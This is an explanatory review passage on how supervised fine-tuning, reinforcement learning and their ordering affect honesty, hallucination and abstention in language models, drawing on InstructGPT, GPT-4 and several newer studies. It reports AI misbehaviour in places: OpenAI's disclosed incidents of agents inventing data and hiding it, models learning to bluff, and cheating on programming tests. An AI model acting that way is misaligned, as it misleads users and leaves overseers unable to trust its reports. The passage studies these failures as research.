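Most of the reward experiments used small models trained on a single task. Developers train much larger models on many kinds of request at once, and OpenAI has published several comparisons from such runs.

### Hallucination in InstructGPT

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, the default model for its paying developers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe a slightly different version, which they trained at three sizes, from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. They used contractors' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, and contractors' rankings of model outputs to train the reward model for reinforcement learning.

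OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares models from different training stages on customers' prompts. In tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, contractors found made-up information in 41.4 percent of outputs from GPT-3, 7.8 percent from the SFT model and 17.2 percent from InstructGPT. So the common claim that InstructGPT hallucinated more than the SFT model is correct. The paper by Ouyang and colleagues gives InstructGPT's rate as 21 percent, which makes the gap larger.

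These numbers combine the three model sizes, and the average gap is 9.4 points. One reader of Goldberg's note replied that only the largest model got worse. If that is right, and each size contributed equally to the average, the gap at the largest size must be at least 28 points.

Reinforcement learning may not have caused the increase, because it did not start from the SFT model in this comparison. OpenAI had trained that model on the demonstrations for 16 passes and selected it for its high score from the reward model. Reinforcement learning started from a different model, which had trained for only two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. The comparison does not include this two-pass model's hallucination rate. If that rate was already around 17 percent, reinforcement learning did not cause the increase.

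The measure also depends on output length, because contractors marked only whether each output contained a hallucination. If each claim has an independent 2 percent chance of being invented, an output with four claims has a 7.8 percent chance of containing at least one invention, and an output with nine claims has a 16.6 percent chance. A model that learned to write longer answers could therefore produce the whole gap without inventing a larger share of its claims.

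Even a real increase would be weak evidence about knowledge mismatch, because the prompt in these tasks contains the necessary information, and Goldberg explicitly excluded such tasks from his argument. The reward is a more likely cause. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritize helpfulness when ranking outputs for training, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

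### TruthfulQA by stage

Ouyang and colleagues also tested each stage on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. Classifier models labeled each answer for whether it was true and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative.

Ouyang and colleagues report two versions of the reinforcement-trained model. One was trained only on its own answers, while the other, which they call InstructGPT, also kept training on GPT-3's pretraining text because reinforcement learning alone had lowered scores on reading comprehension and translation. The table shows results for the largest models. Every prompt contained six example questions with answers, and the prompts in the second set of rows also included an instruction to say "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

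| Prompt | Model | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | GPT-3 | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| Examples | SFT | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| Examples | Reinforcement learning only | 75.2% | 0.3% | 24.5% |
| Examples | InstructGPT | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |
| Examples and instruction | GPT-3 | 24.2% | 19.6% | 56.2% |
| Examples and instruction | SFT | 20.6% | 64.6% | 14.8% |
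| Examples and instruction | Reinforcement learning only | 58.8% | 35.6% | 5.6% |
| Examples and instruction | InstructGPT | 31.5% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

InstructGPT gave far fewer false answers than the SFT model when the prompt contained only examples, but more than twice as many when the prompt also included the instruction. The paper could therefore be cited as evidence that either model is more truthful.

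Across three model sizes and three prompts, the version without pretraining text gave a larger share of true answers than the SFT model in all nine comparisons, while InstructGPT did so in only three. Web text repeats many of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for, so continuing to imitate it may have undone some of the benefit. This is modest evidence for on-policy feedback, but results for the model from which reinforcement learning started are again missing.

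TruthfulQA measures truthfulness, not honesty. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare the models' outputs with the models' beliefs.

### Calibration in GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's calibration before and after post-training. On a subset of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, the calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show whether SFT or reinforcement learning caused the increase.

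Either SFT or reinforcement learning could make a model overconfident. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, reinforcement learning multiplies each option's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before normalization, where $r$ is the option's average score. Suppose a calibrated model gives two answers probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and $\beta$ is 0.1, training raises the first answer's probability to about 92 percent, although it is still right only 60 percent of the time. Too much SFT can have the same effect. InstructGPT's SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, but Ouyang and colleagues trained them for 16 passes because people preferred the results.

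Measuring calibration on a checkpoint between the two stages would settle the matter for GPT-4, but it wouldn't show whether GPT-4 became less honest, because it measures the probabilities behind an answer, not the confidence the text expresses. In the 100-question example, the model that copied its demonstrator had perfectly calibrated probabilities but still bluffed 30 times.

System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, usually report on the finished model, so they seldom help with this question. OLMo 3 is more useful because its developer also released the intermediate checkpoints. In tests by Becker and colleagues, the biographies these checkpoints wrote became more accurate with each training stage. But each stage also used new data, so crediting the method would require a comparison with the SFT checkpoint after an equal amount of further supervised training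 on the same prompts.

### Rewarding truthfulness and other traits

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI describe a much better controlled experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They rewarded a model for 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness about its own reasoning and uncertainty, fairness, and willingness to accept correction. A language model wrote the training conversations and the criteria for grading the replies. The conversations were set in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering.

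In one conversation, a user writing about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. A good reply retracts the claim, doesn't invent a replacement, and offers only statements the user can check. Rewarding this reply rewards honesty in the sense used here, because the model has to report its own mistake.

The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. One received OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data, and the other received that data with 5 percent replaced by the new conversations. They compared the models on 53 public and internal tests, all built independently of the new conversations.

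The model trained with the new conversations did better on 44 of the 53 tests and scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant. The model improved on the MASK test, which measures lying under pressure, and on a test of deception in tool use, although the new conversations did not reward honest tool use.

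To see how far the effect could spread, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model with new conversations about health only. It beat the standard model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663, and its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

In the most important control, the researchers kept the same conversations but changed the reward. When they rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, compared with seven when they rewarded beneficial traits. All of these models trained on their own answers, so on-policy text can't explain the difference. This agrees with the smaller experiments, in which the reward determined whether a model learned to bluff.

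Two results make the improvement look smaller than the headline number:

- **Realistic prompts.** Sixteen of the tests use data from real use of OpenAI's products. The average gain on these was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37.
- **Refusals.** The model refused 23.9 percent of prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 percent for the standard model. In everyday conversations the rate rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. Refusing doesn't account for all of the gain, since the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only prompts that both models answered.

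Jagadeesh and colleagues did not include a supervised comparison in their main experiments. Fine-tuning the same model on good written answers to the same conversations would have shown whether the model needed to produce its own. There is some reason to think supervised training would produce part of the improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026), in which training on documents that explain the reasons for good behavior improved results on new tests more than demonstrations alone did, and some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning.

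A second missing comparison is a run that rewards truthfulness alone. The 15 traits were rewarded together, so the gain in honesty could come from any of them. A model that has learned to avoid unnecessary risks, for example, might also make fewer unsupported claims.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured the damage outside medicine. On a set of general alignment questions, the model with beneficial-trait training scored 0.07 lower than before, while a model with no reinforcement learning scored 0.46 lower. They did not test a model with standard reinforcement learning here, and they point out that it might have resisted just as well.

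The experiments also don't show how well the method works on other developers' models. Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed the new conversations into OpenAI's standard training data and call for experiments in other development settings and on more varied model families.

### Invented data in OpenAI's incident reports

In one test prompt from the June paper, a student has lost the measurements from a chemistry experiment and has 45 minutes to hand in the report. The standard model suggested typical values, labeled as illustrative. The model with beneficial-trait training told the student not to invent numbers and to state that the data were lost.

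In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents that involved models hiding mistakes and making up data, according to *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026). In one case, a model in real use could not find the data it needed, invented some, and did not say so until someone asked. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these disclosures were the first under a new reporting framework.

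Knowledge mismatch in its original form does not explain this case well. A model that misremembers a date may have no sign that it is wrong, but this model had the failed search in its own record of the task. It could also report the invention when asked, much as models do in confession training, but it lacked the habit of volunteering the information.

Either stage of training could have caused that omission. Demonstrators who always found the data would never have shown the model how to report a failed search. A grader that checked whether a table was complete, but not where the numbers came from, would have rewarded invented numbers as highly as real ones. These are guesses about the cause, and one incident isn't enough to choose between them.

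The incidents are consistent with the June results, which compare two experimental models rather than OpenAI's products. But they are evidence against assuming that reinforcement learning on a model's own work, now a standard part of OpenAI's training, will make the model report honestly. Six selected cases also can't show how often such failures occur. To estimate that and learn whether the failures arise before or during reinforcement learning, OpenAI could give the same search task to checkpoints from before and after that stage, remove the data in half of the runs, and count how often each checkpoint admits, without being asked, that it found nothing.

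## Evidence on the order of supervised and reinforcement stages

Testing OpenAI's checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning would show how that stage affected honesty, but not whether another order of stages would have worked better.

| Order | Expected benefit for honesty | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then on-policy training | Demonstrations supply ways to express doubt, and feedback teaches when to use them | Demonstrations also teach bluffing, which feedback must undo |
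| On-policy training alone | The model never copies a demonstrator who knows more | The model may abstain too rarely for a reward to have any effect |
| SFT last | The model quickly learns new facts or a new style | It may lose honest habits and finish on answers that ignore what it knows |
| Alternating or mixed stages | One kind of training can repair damage from the other | The two signals may conflict on the same question |

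Very few studies change the order of the two stages and then measure honesty or hallucination. The closest, from Meta, compares reinforcement learning with and without SFT beforehand. Most of the other evidence concerns forgetting or accuracy in mathematics, so applying it to honesty is an inference.

### Why SFT usually comes first

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model samples. Suppose a model abstains with probability $q$ each time it answers an unfamiliar question. The chance that a GRPO group of $n$ answers contains at least one abstention is

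$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

| Chance of abstaining, per answer | Groups of eight with at least one abstention |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99.6% |

If the model abstains in 0.1 percent of its samples, only about one in 125 groups of eight contains an abstention, and the reward for abstaining has no effect in the others. When an abstention does appear and the other seven answers are wrong and score lower, its advantage is about +2.65, which strongly reinforces it. Learning from such a low rate is therefore slow but possible. Training also rewards the model for answering questions it knows, which may make abstention even rarer. If a short SFT stage first raises the rate to 10 percent, more than half of the groups contain an abstention.

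In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues taught abstention without adding an SFT stage, perhaps because their Llama model already abstained on 14.8 percent of questions. If that rate were the same for every question, 72 percent of groups of eight responses would contain at least one abstention. In practice, "on-policy training alone" often means that the researchers added no SFT to a model its developer had already fine-tuned.

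The same problem arises with the format of an answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model whose search queries were malformed before SFT, so every attempt failed the format check in the same way and the reward stayed flat. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls SFT followed by reinforcement learning common practice, and considers SFT essential when a model can't produce enough good answers by itself. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, starts with SFT on 9 million examples, continues with six stages for reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and ends with RLHF for open-ended answers that no program can check. The final model's honesty may therefore depend heavily on whether the reward model penalizes guesses.

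In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) applied the usual order to abstention. They first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,600 worked examples, which taught it the answer format and how to explain what information a question lacks. They then trained it with GRPO on a mix of about 70 percent answerable and 30 percent unanswerable questions. The final model handled unanswerable questions much better than the original model and about as well as some far larger ones.

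The reward in this second stage teaches a model to detect when a question is missing information, but discourages it from admitting that it doesn't know the answer to an answerable question. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, or 1 point if the model also identifies what is missing. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" −1. A model that can't solve an answerable problem therefore scores higher by guessing than by admitting it can't solve it.

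### Demonstrations inside GRPO groups

Doing SFT first doesn't always solve the sampling problem. In a study of honest deductive reasoning, Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on two kinds of puzzle. In one, the model reads sentences comparing the prices of dishes and must work out one price or answer "Unknown". Half of these puzzles lack a sentence needed for the solution. In the other, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises.

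GRPO alone taught all three models to answer "Unknown" to every price puzzle. Before training, each model solved less than 1 percent of the answerable puzzles, but two of them correctly said "Unknown" on 17 to 19 percent of the unanswerable ones. For those two, abstaining was the only rewarded behavior they sampled often, so training probably reinforced it until they gave no other answer. The same process can also produce a model that never abstains.

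Their remedy, ANCHOR, adds a correct worked solution to each group as if the model had sampled it. This demonstration has less influence the more often the model solves the puzzle itself. Suppose a group contains the demonstration and seven of the model's own answers, with one reward for success and a lower one for failure. If all seven answers fail, the demonstration has an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, and the update raises its probability much as SFT would. The advantage falls to 1 if three of the seven succeed, and to zero if all seven do.

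The table shows overall accuracy. Always answering "Unknown" scores 50 percent on the price puzzles, and guessing scores about 50 percent on the logic puzzles.

| Training | Prices: 0.6B | Prices: 1.7B | Prices: 3B | Logic: 0.6B | Logic: 1.7B | Logic: 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 61.0% | 78.3% | 50.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 52.5% | 61.4% | 51.3% | 58.0% | 64.3% | 51.7% |
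| GRPO with demonstrations in each group | 60.6% | 99.3% | 65.7% | 83.0% | 86.0% | 78.3% |
| GRPO on easier puzzles first | 50.0% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |

Starting with SFT helped noticeably in only one of the six cases, and it lowered accuracy on the logic puzzles for the two smaller models. Starting with easier puzzles, without any demonstrations, worked well in five cases. The most important factor was probably whether the model's groups contained successes to learn from, and SFT was only one way to provide them.

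The puzzles contain all the information needed to solve them, so the demonstrations involve no knowledge mismatch. With factual questions, the same method could teach the model to bluff. If the model never gets the Iron Bridge's opening year right, the method gives maximum weight to a demonstration that says "1781", which the model doesn't know. For such questions, the demonstration should probably say "I don't know", though no experiment here tests this.

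### Reinforcement learning with and without SFT beforehand

In their content-moderation study at Meta, Liu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning directly on a base model. The model's explanations increasingly lost their structure, went off topic or failed to follow instructions. Starting with SFT prevented this but led to more false or unsupported claims. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the explanations and a separate hallucination detector to check the factual claims.

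The comparison is better evidence that SFT stabilizes training than that it makes models less factual. Each approach appears to have its own honesty problem, but neither run rewarded accurate explanations, and the explanations got shorter, which distorts the error counts.

The amount of SFT also affects how much reinforcement learning can add afterward. On three moderation tasks, reinforcement learning alone on a few hundred examples often matched SFT on tens of thousands. After SFT on a few thousand examples, reinforcement learning raised the share of violations found, at 90 percent precision, by 5 to 15 percentage points. The gain was smaller after SFT on tens of thousands. Liu and colleagues think heavy SFT ties the model to learned patterns and limits exploration, though a model that already does well also has less room to improve.

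These studies didn't measure how the amount of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) affects honesty. But if demonstrators almost never abstain, a model that copies them more closely will also abstain less, leaving fewer abstentions for later feedback to reward. A moderate SFT stage that includes examples of uncertainty where it is warranted seems safer than a long one without them.

Some evidence suggests that SFT on corrections can't easily replace the on-policy stage. *Features as Rewards* (2026) compared SFT on examples of corrected hallucinations with reinforcement learning. In one setting, SFT reduced hallucinations less than a third as much as reinforcement learning did. In another, SFT improved on the original model by 8 percentage points but remained more than 15 points behind reinforcement learning. The researchers tried several SFT configurations, but the comparison was unequal because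 expanding the SFT dataset to match the reinforcement learning batches would have cost too much.

Running an on-policy stage last does not guarantee honesty either. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining when a task lacked necessary information. Another GRPO stage then improved abstention in four model families because it rewarded checking efficiently whether the information was complete.

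### What happens when SFT comes last

A final SFT stage can make a model too willing or too reluctant to answer, depending on the training labels. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), SFT on answers to questions about images lowered the rate of correct abstention by 1.8 percentage points. A further SFT stage, which taught abstention with 1,354 training examples, more than reversed this drop. But the model lost 140 correct answers and corrected only 33 old errors. The lost answers included 34 of the 57 that the earlier SFT stage had taught it.

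Thinking Machines tested whether on-policy training could repair the damage from a late supervised stage. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well, to predict the text of those documents. In some runs it mixed in general chat answers that Qwen3-8B had written. It then ran on-policy distillation on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

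| Model | Correct on questions about the documents | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

No mixture of documents and chat preserved the original instruction-following score. Distillation recovered four of the six points that the 70/30 model had lost, and the model kept its new knowledge. Both the loss and the recovery were small, since Thinking Machines started the distillation from the 70/30 model, which scored 79 percent, rather than from the model that scored 45 percent.

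Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions even when Thinking Machines used SFT to train it on a fixed set of its own answers. The company's explanation is that each small batch differs slightly from the model's full distribution, so the first updates change the model, and the fixed answers then become increasingly off-policy. On-policy distillation instead samples new answers as the student changes and keeps moving the student back toward a fixed teacher.

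The Thinking Machines experiment measures instruction following, not honesty. A developer could try the same repair using an earlier model that abstains well as the teacher, but the choice of prompts would matter. The original Qwen3-8B wasn't trained on the company's documents, so as a teacher it might favor "I don't know" on questions that the student has just learned to answer. Thinking Machines avoided this problem by using prompts unrelated to the documents.

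### Why on-policy training forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation for this kind of damage. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with a simple reward for success, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. At similar accuracy on the new task, GRPO left scores on these benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially. The GRPO runs had no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model.

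Forgetting closely followed how far training had moved the model on the *new* task, measured as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the new task, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the trained model. A curve fitted to this quantity explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models. For a small image classifier, where the researchers could run hundreds of experiments, it explained 96 percent, far more than any measure of changes in the weights.

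On-policy updates tend to keep a model close to its original policy because they reweight answers it already gives. Suppose a model responds to an unfamiliar question with "I don't know" 6 percent of the time, "I'm not sure" 3 percent and "I can't recall" 1 percent, and otherwise guesses. If all three phrases are rewarded, keeping only the rewarded answers produces a policy that uses them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, in the same proportions as before. The KL divergence of this new policy from the old one is $\log(1/0.1)$, or about 2.3, the lowest possible for a policy that always abstains. Training on demonstrations that all use "I can't recall" would push the model to a policy with a divergence of $\log(1/0.01)$, or about 4.6.

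Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the successful policy closest to the one it started from. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions. The proof also uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, although both directions predicted it well in the image classifier.

Two experiments suggest that on-policy text, rather than negative feedback, protected the old abilities. Training only on the model's own correct answers, without penalizing wrong ones, behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method that did penalize wrong answers behaved like SFT. In the image classifier, however, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the model's existing predictions. Supervised training can therefore preserve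 abilities too, if the developer can find such labels.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) agrees that GRPO moves models less and causes less forgetting than SFT, but finds a weaker link between the two, with a correlation of only 0.52. A larger KL divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Distance from the starting model is therefore a useful warning sign, but not a substitute for testing the behavior a developer wants to keep.

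Staying close to the starting model should help preserve a habit of admitting uncertainty, but it may equally preserve a habit of bluffing on subjects that the later training doesn't cover. On-policy training also doesn't protect a behavior that its reward discourages. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, rewarding only correct answers nearly eliminated some models' refusals.

### Learning from demonstrations on-policy

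On-policy training usually needs a reward or a stronger teacher, while a developer may have only written demonstrations. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a method for this case called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT):

1. The student, which sees only the question, writes an answer.
2. A teacher copy of the same model receives the question and a demonstration, and assigns probabilities to each possible next token in the student's answer.
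3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, so that the teacher also improves.

The teacher doesn't simply repeat the demonstration. On a tool-use task, it solved every example with the demonstration and 42 percent without it. It also stayed closer to the original model than a model trained by SFT did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

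The experiments also compare stage orders. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three subjects, then tested it on TruthfulQA. In one version, they used the Thinking Machines repair, which follows SFT with on-policy distillation from the original model.

| Training | TruthfulQA after science | TruthfulQA after tool use | TruthfulQA after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
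| SFT last | 36.8 | 37.5 | 39.8 |
| SFT, then on-policy distillation | 45.2 | 49.1 | 42.3 |
| SDFT | 46.5 | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Running SFT last lowered the TruthfulQA score by 8 to 11 points. An on-policy stage afterward repaired most or all of the loss in two subjects but less than a third of it in medicine. SDFT avoided nearly all of the loss and gave the highest accuracy on each new task. This is the best evidence here that the order of stages can affect something close to honesty, though TruthfulQA doesn't test whether a model admits what it doesn't know.

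SDFT could still teach bluffing, because its teacher is given a demonstration that the student lacks. In Zhang, Peng and colleagues' experiments on stated confidence, a teacher given the solution taught its student to express near-certainty. Shenfeld and colleagues noticed a related problem in which students sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when the prompt contained no text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training suppressed the phrase, but doesn't address unjustified confidence later in the answer.

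The method also takes about four times as long as SFT and needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On science questions, it scored below SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points above it with 7 billion parameters and 7 points above it with 14 billion. A follow-up, *iSDFT* (2026), criticizes the original method for treating the teacher's prediction as the complete solution at every step, and instead sets how much of the teacher's information the student's target should contain.

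### Alternating and mixed stages

Thinking Machines suggests alternating between supervised training on new material and distillation to recover old behavior. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) lists several methods that mix the two signals more closely, including reinforcement learning on a mixture of expert and student answers, alternating passes over unsolved problems, and training on answers that an expert begins and the student finishes.

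Many mixed-policy methods appeared to beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning, but *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the advantage to software bugs. One bug caused the optimizer to use only the first part of each batch during SFT. Another gave the wrong weights to examples of different lengths. Fixing both raised an SFT model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0. The mixed-policy methods used different training software, so the main bug did not affect them.

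With corrected SFT, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained in the standard order averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2 for the best of five mixed methods. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.7, compared with 21.5. The Llama model earned about 60 percent of the possible reward from the start of its reinforcement stage because SFT had already taught it much of the mathematics, while the mixed methods started near zero. On three tests outside mathematics, however, one mixed method beat the standard order with the Qwen model, 62.5 to 59.9.

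None of these scores measures honesty. They mainly show that a developer needs a good SFT baseline before concluding that mixing helps. Honesty studies that used the affected software could also have poor SFT baselines.

The few honesty results on mixed training differ. Correct demonstrations improved GRPO on the deductive puzzles, but in Ouyang and colleagues' work on InstructGPT, mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement stage made answers on TruthfulQA less truthful. The demonstrations showed the model when to abstain, while web text contains misconceptions, so the content of the supervised part may matter more than its timing. A direct test would use the same abstention examples and the same penalty for wrong answers in sequential, alternating and mixed training, and count wrong answers and unnecessary refusals.

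### Lowering the payoff partway through

The order of rewards within the reinforcement stage can also matter. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, training with a checker raised the model's success rate $p$, which raised the ratio $pr/b$ of the average reward for an honest attempt to the reward for a bluff. They therefore suggest a schedule they call "generous, then cut", in which the developer first trains with a high reward for honest verdicts, then lowers it once the model's success rate is high enough to keep the ratio above 1.

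The experiments used Datalog logic problems and models that had already gone through SFT. In the easier version, 100 steps of training at a ratio of 3 raised a model's success rate from 0.77 to about 0.87. The payoff was then cut to a level that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.95 but gave the improved model a ratio of 1.06. The improved model stayed 89 to 99 percent honest for another 100 steps. The four runs that trained at the lower payoff from the start fell to between 6 and 48 percent honest before partly recovering.

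The difference was larger on harder problems. For these, the higher-reward phase lasted 200 steps and rewarded only answers with valid evidence, which raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. The table shows the next 160 steps, at the lower reward, with three runs for each schedule.

| Training on the harder problems | Ratio $pr/b$ at the start of the low payoff | Lowest honesty | Honesty after 160 steps |
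|---|---|---|---|
| Low payoff from the start | 0.92 | 4–15% | 20–47% |
| Generous phase, then low payoff | 1.07 | At least 67% | 78–82% |

The generous phase also lets the model's verdicts settle on problems where the unchecked answer is correct, which removes the early push toward bluffing from those problems. In one run on the easier problems, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with random rewards during the generous phase. The success rate didn't rise, and honesty fell to 29 percent after the cut, then recovered to 83 percent. This drop did not occur with the checker.

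The schedule could let a developer use a demanding reward without first teaching the model to bluff. For abstention, it might mean raising the penalty for wrong answers as the model improves, but this is untested. In the harder experiment, the successful models also trained for 360 steps in total, versus 160 for the others, and all three started from the same improved model. The low-payoff runs were still slowly recovering when they ended, so extending them by 200 steps would show how much of the gap comes from the schedule rather than from longer training.
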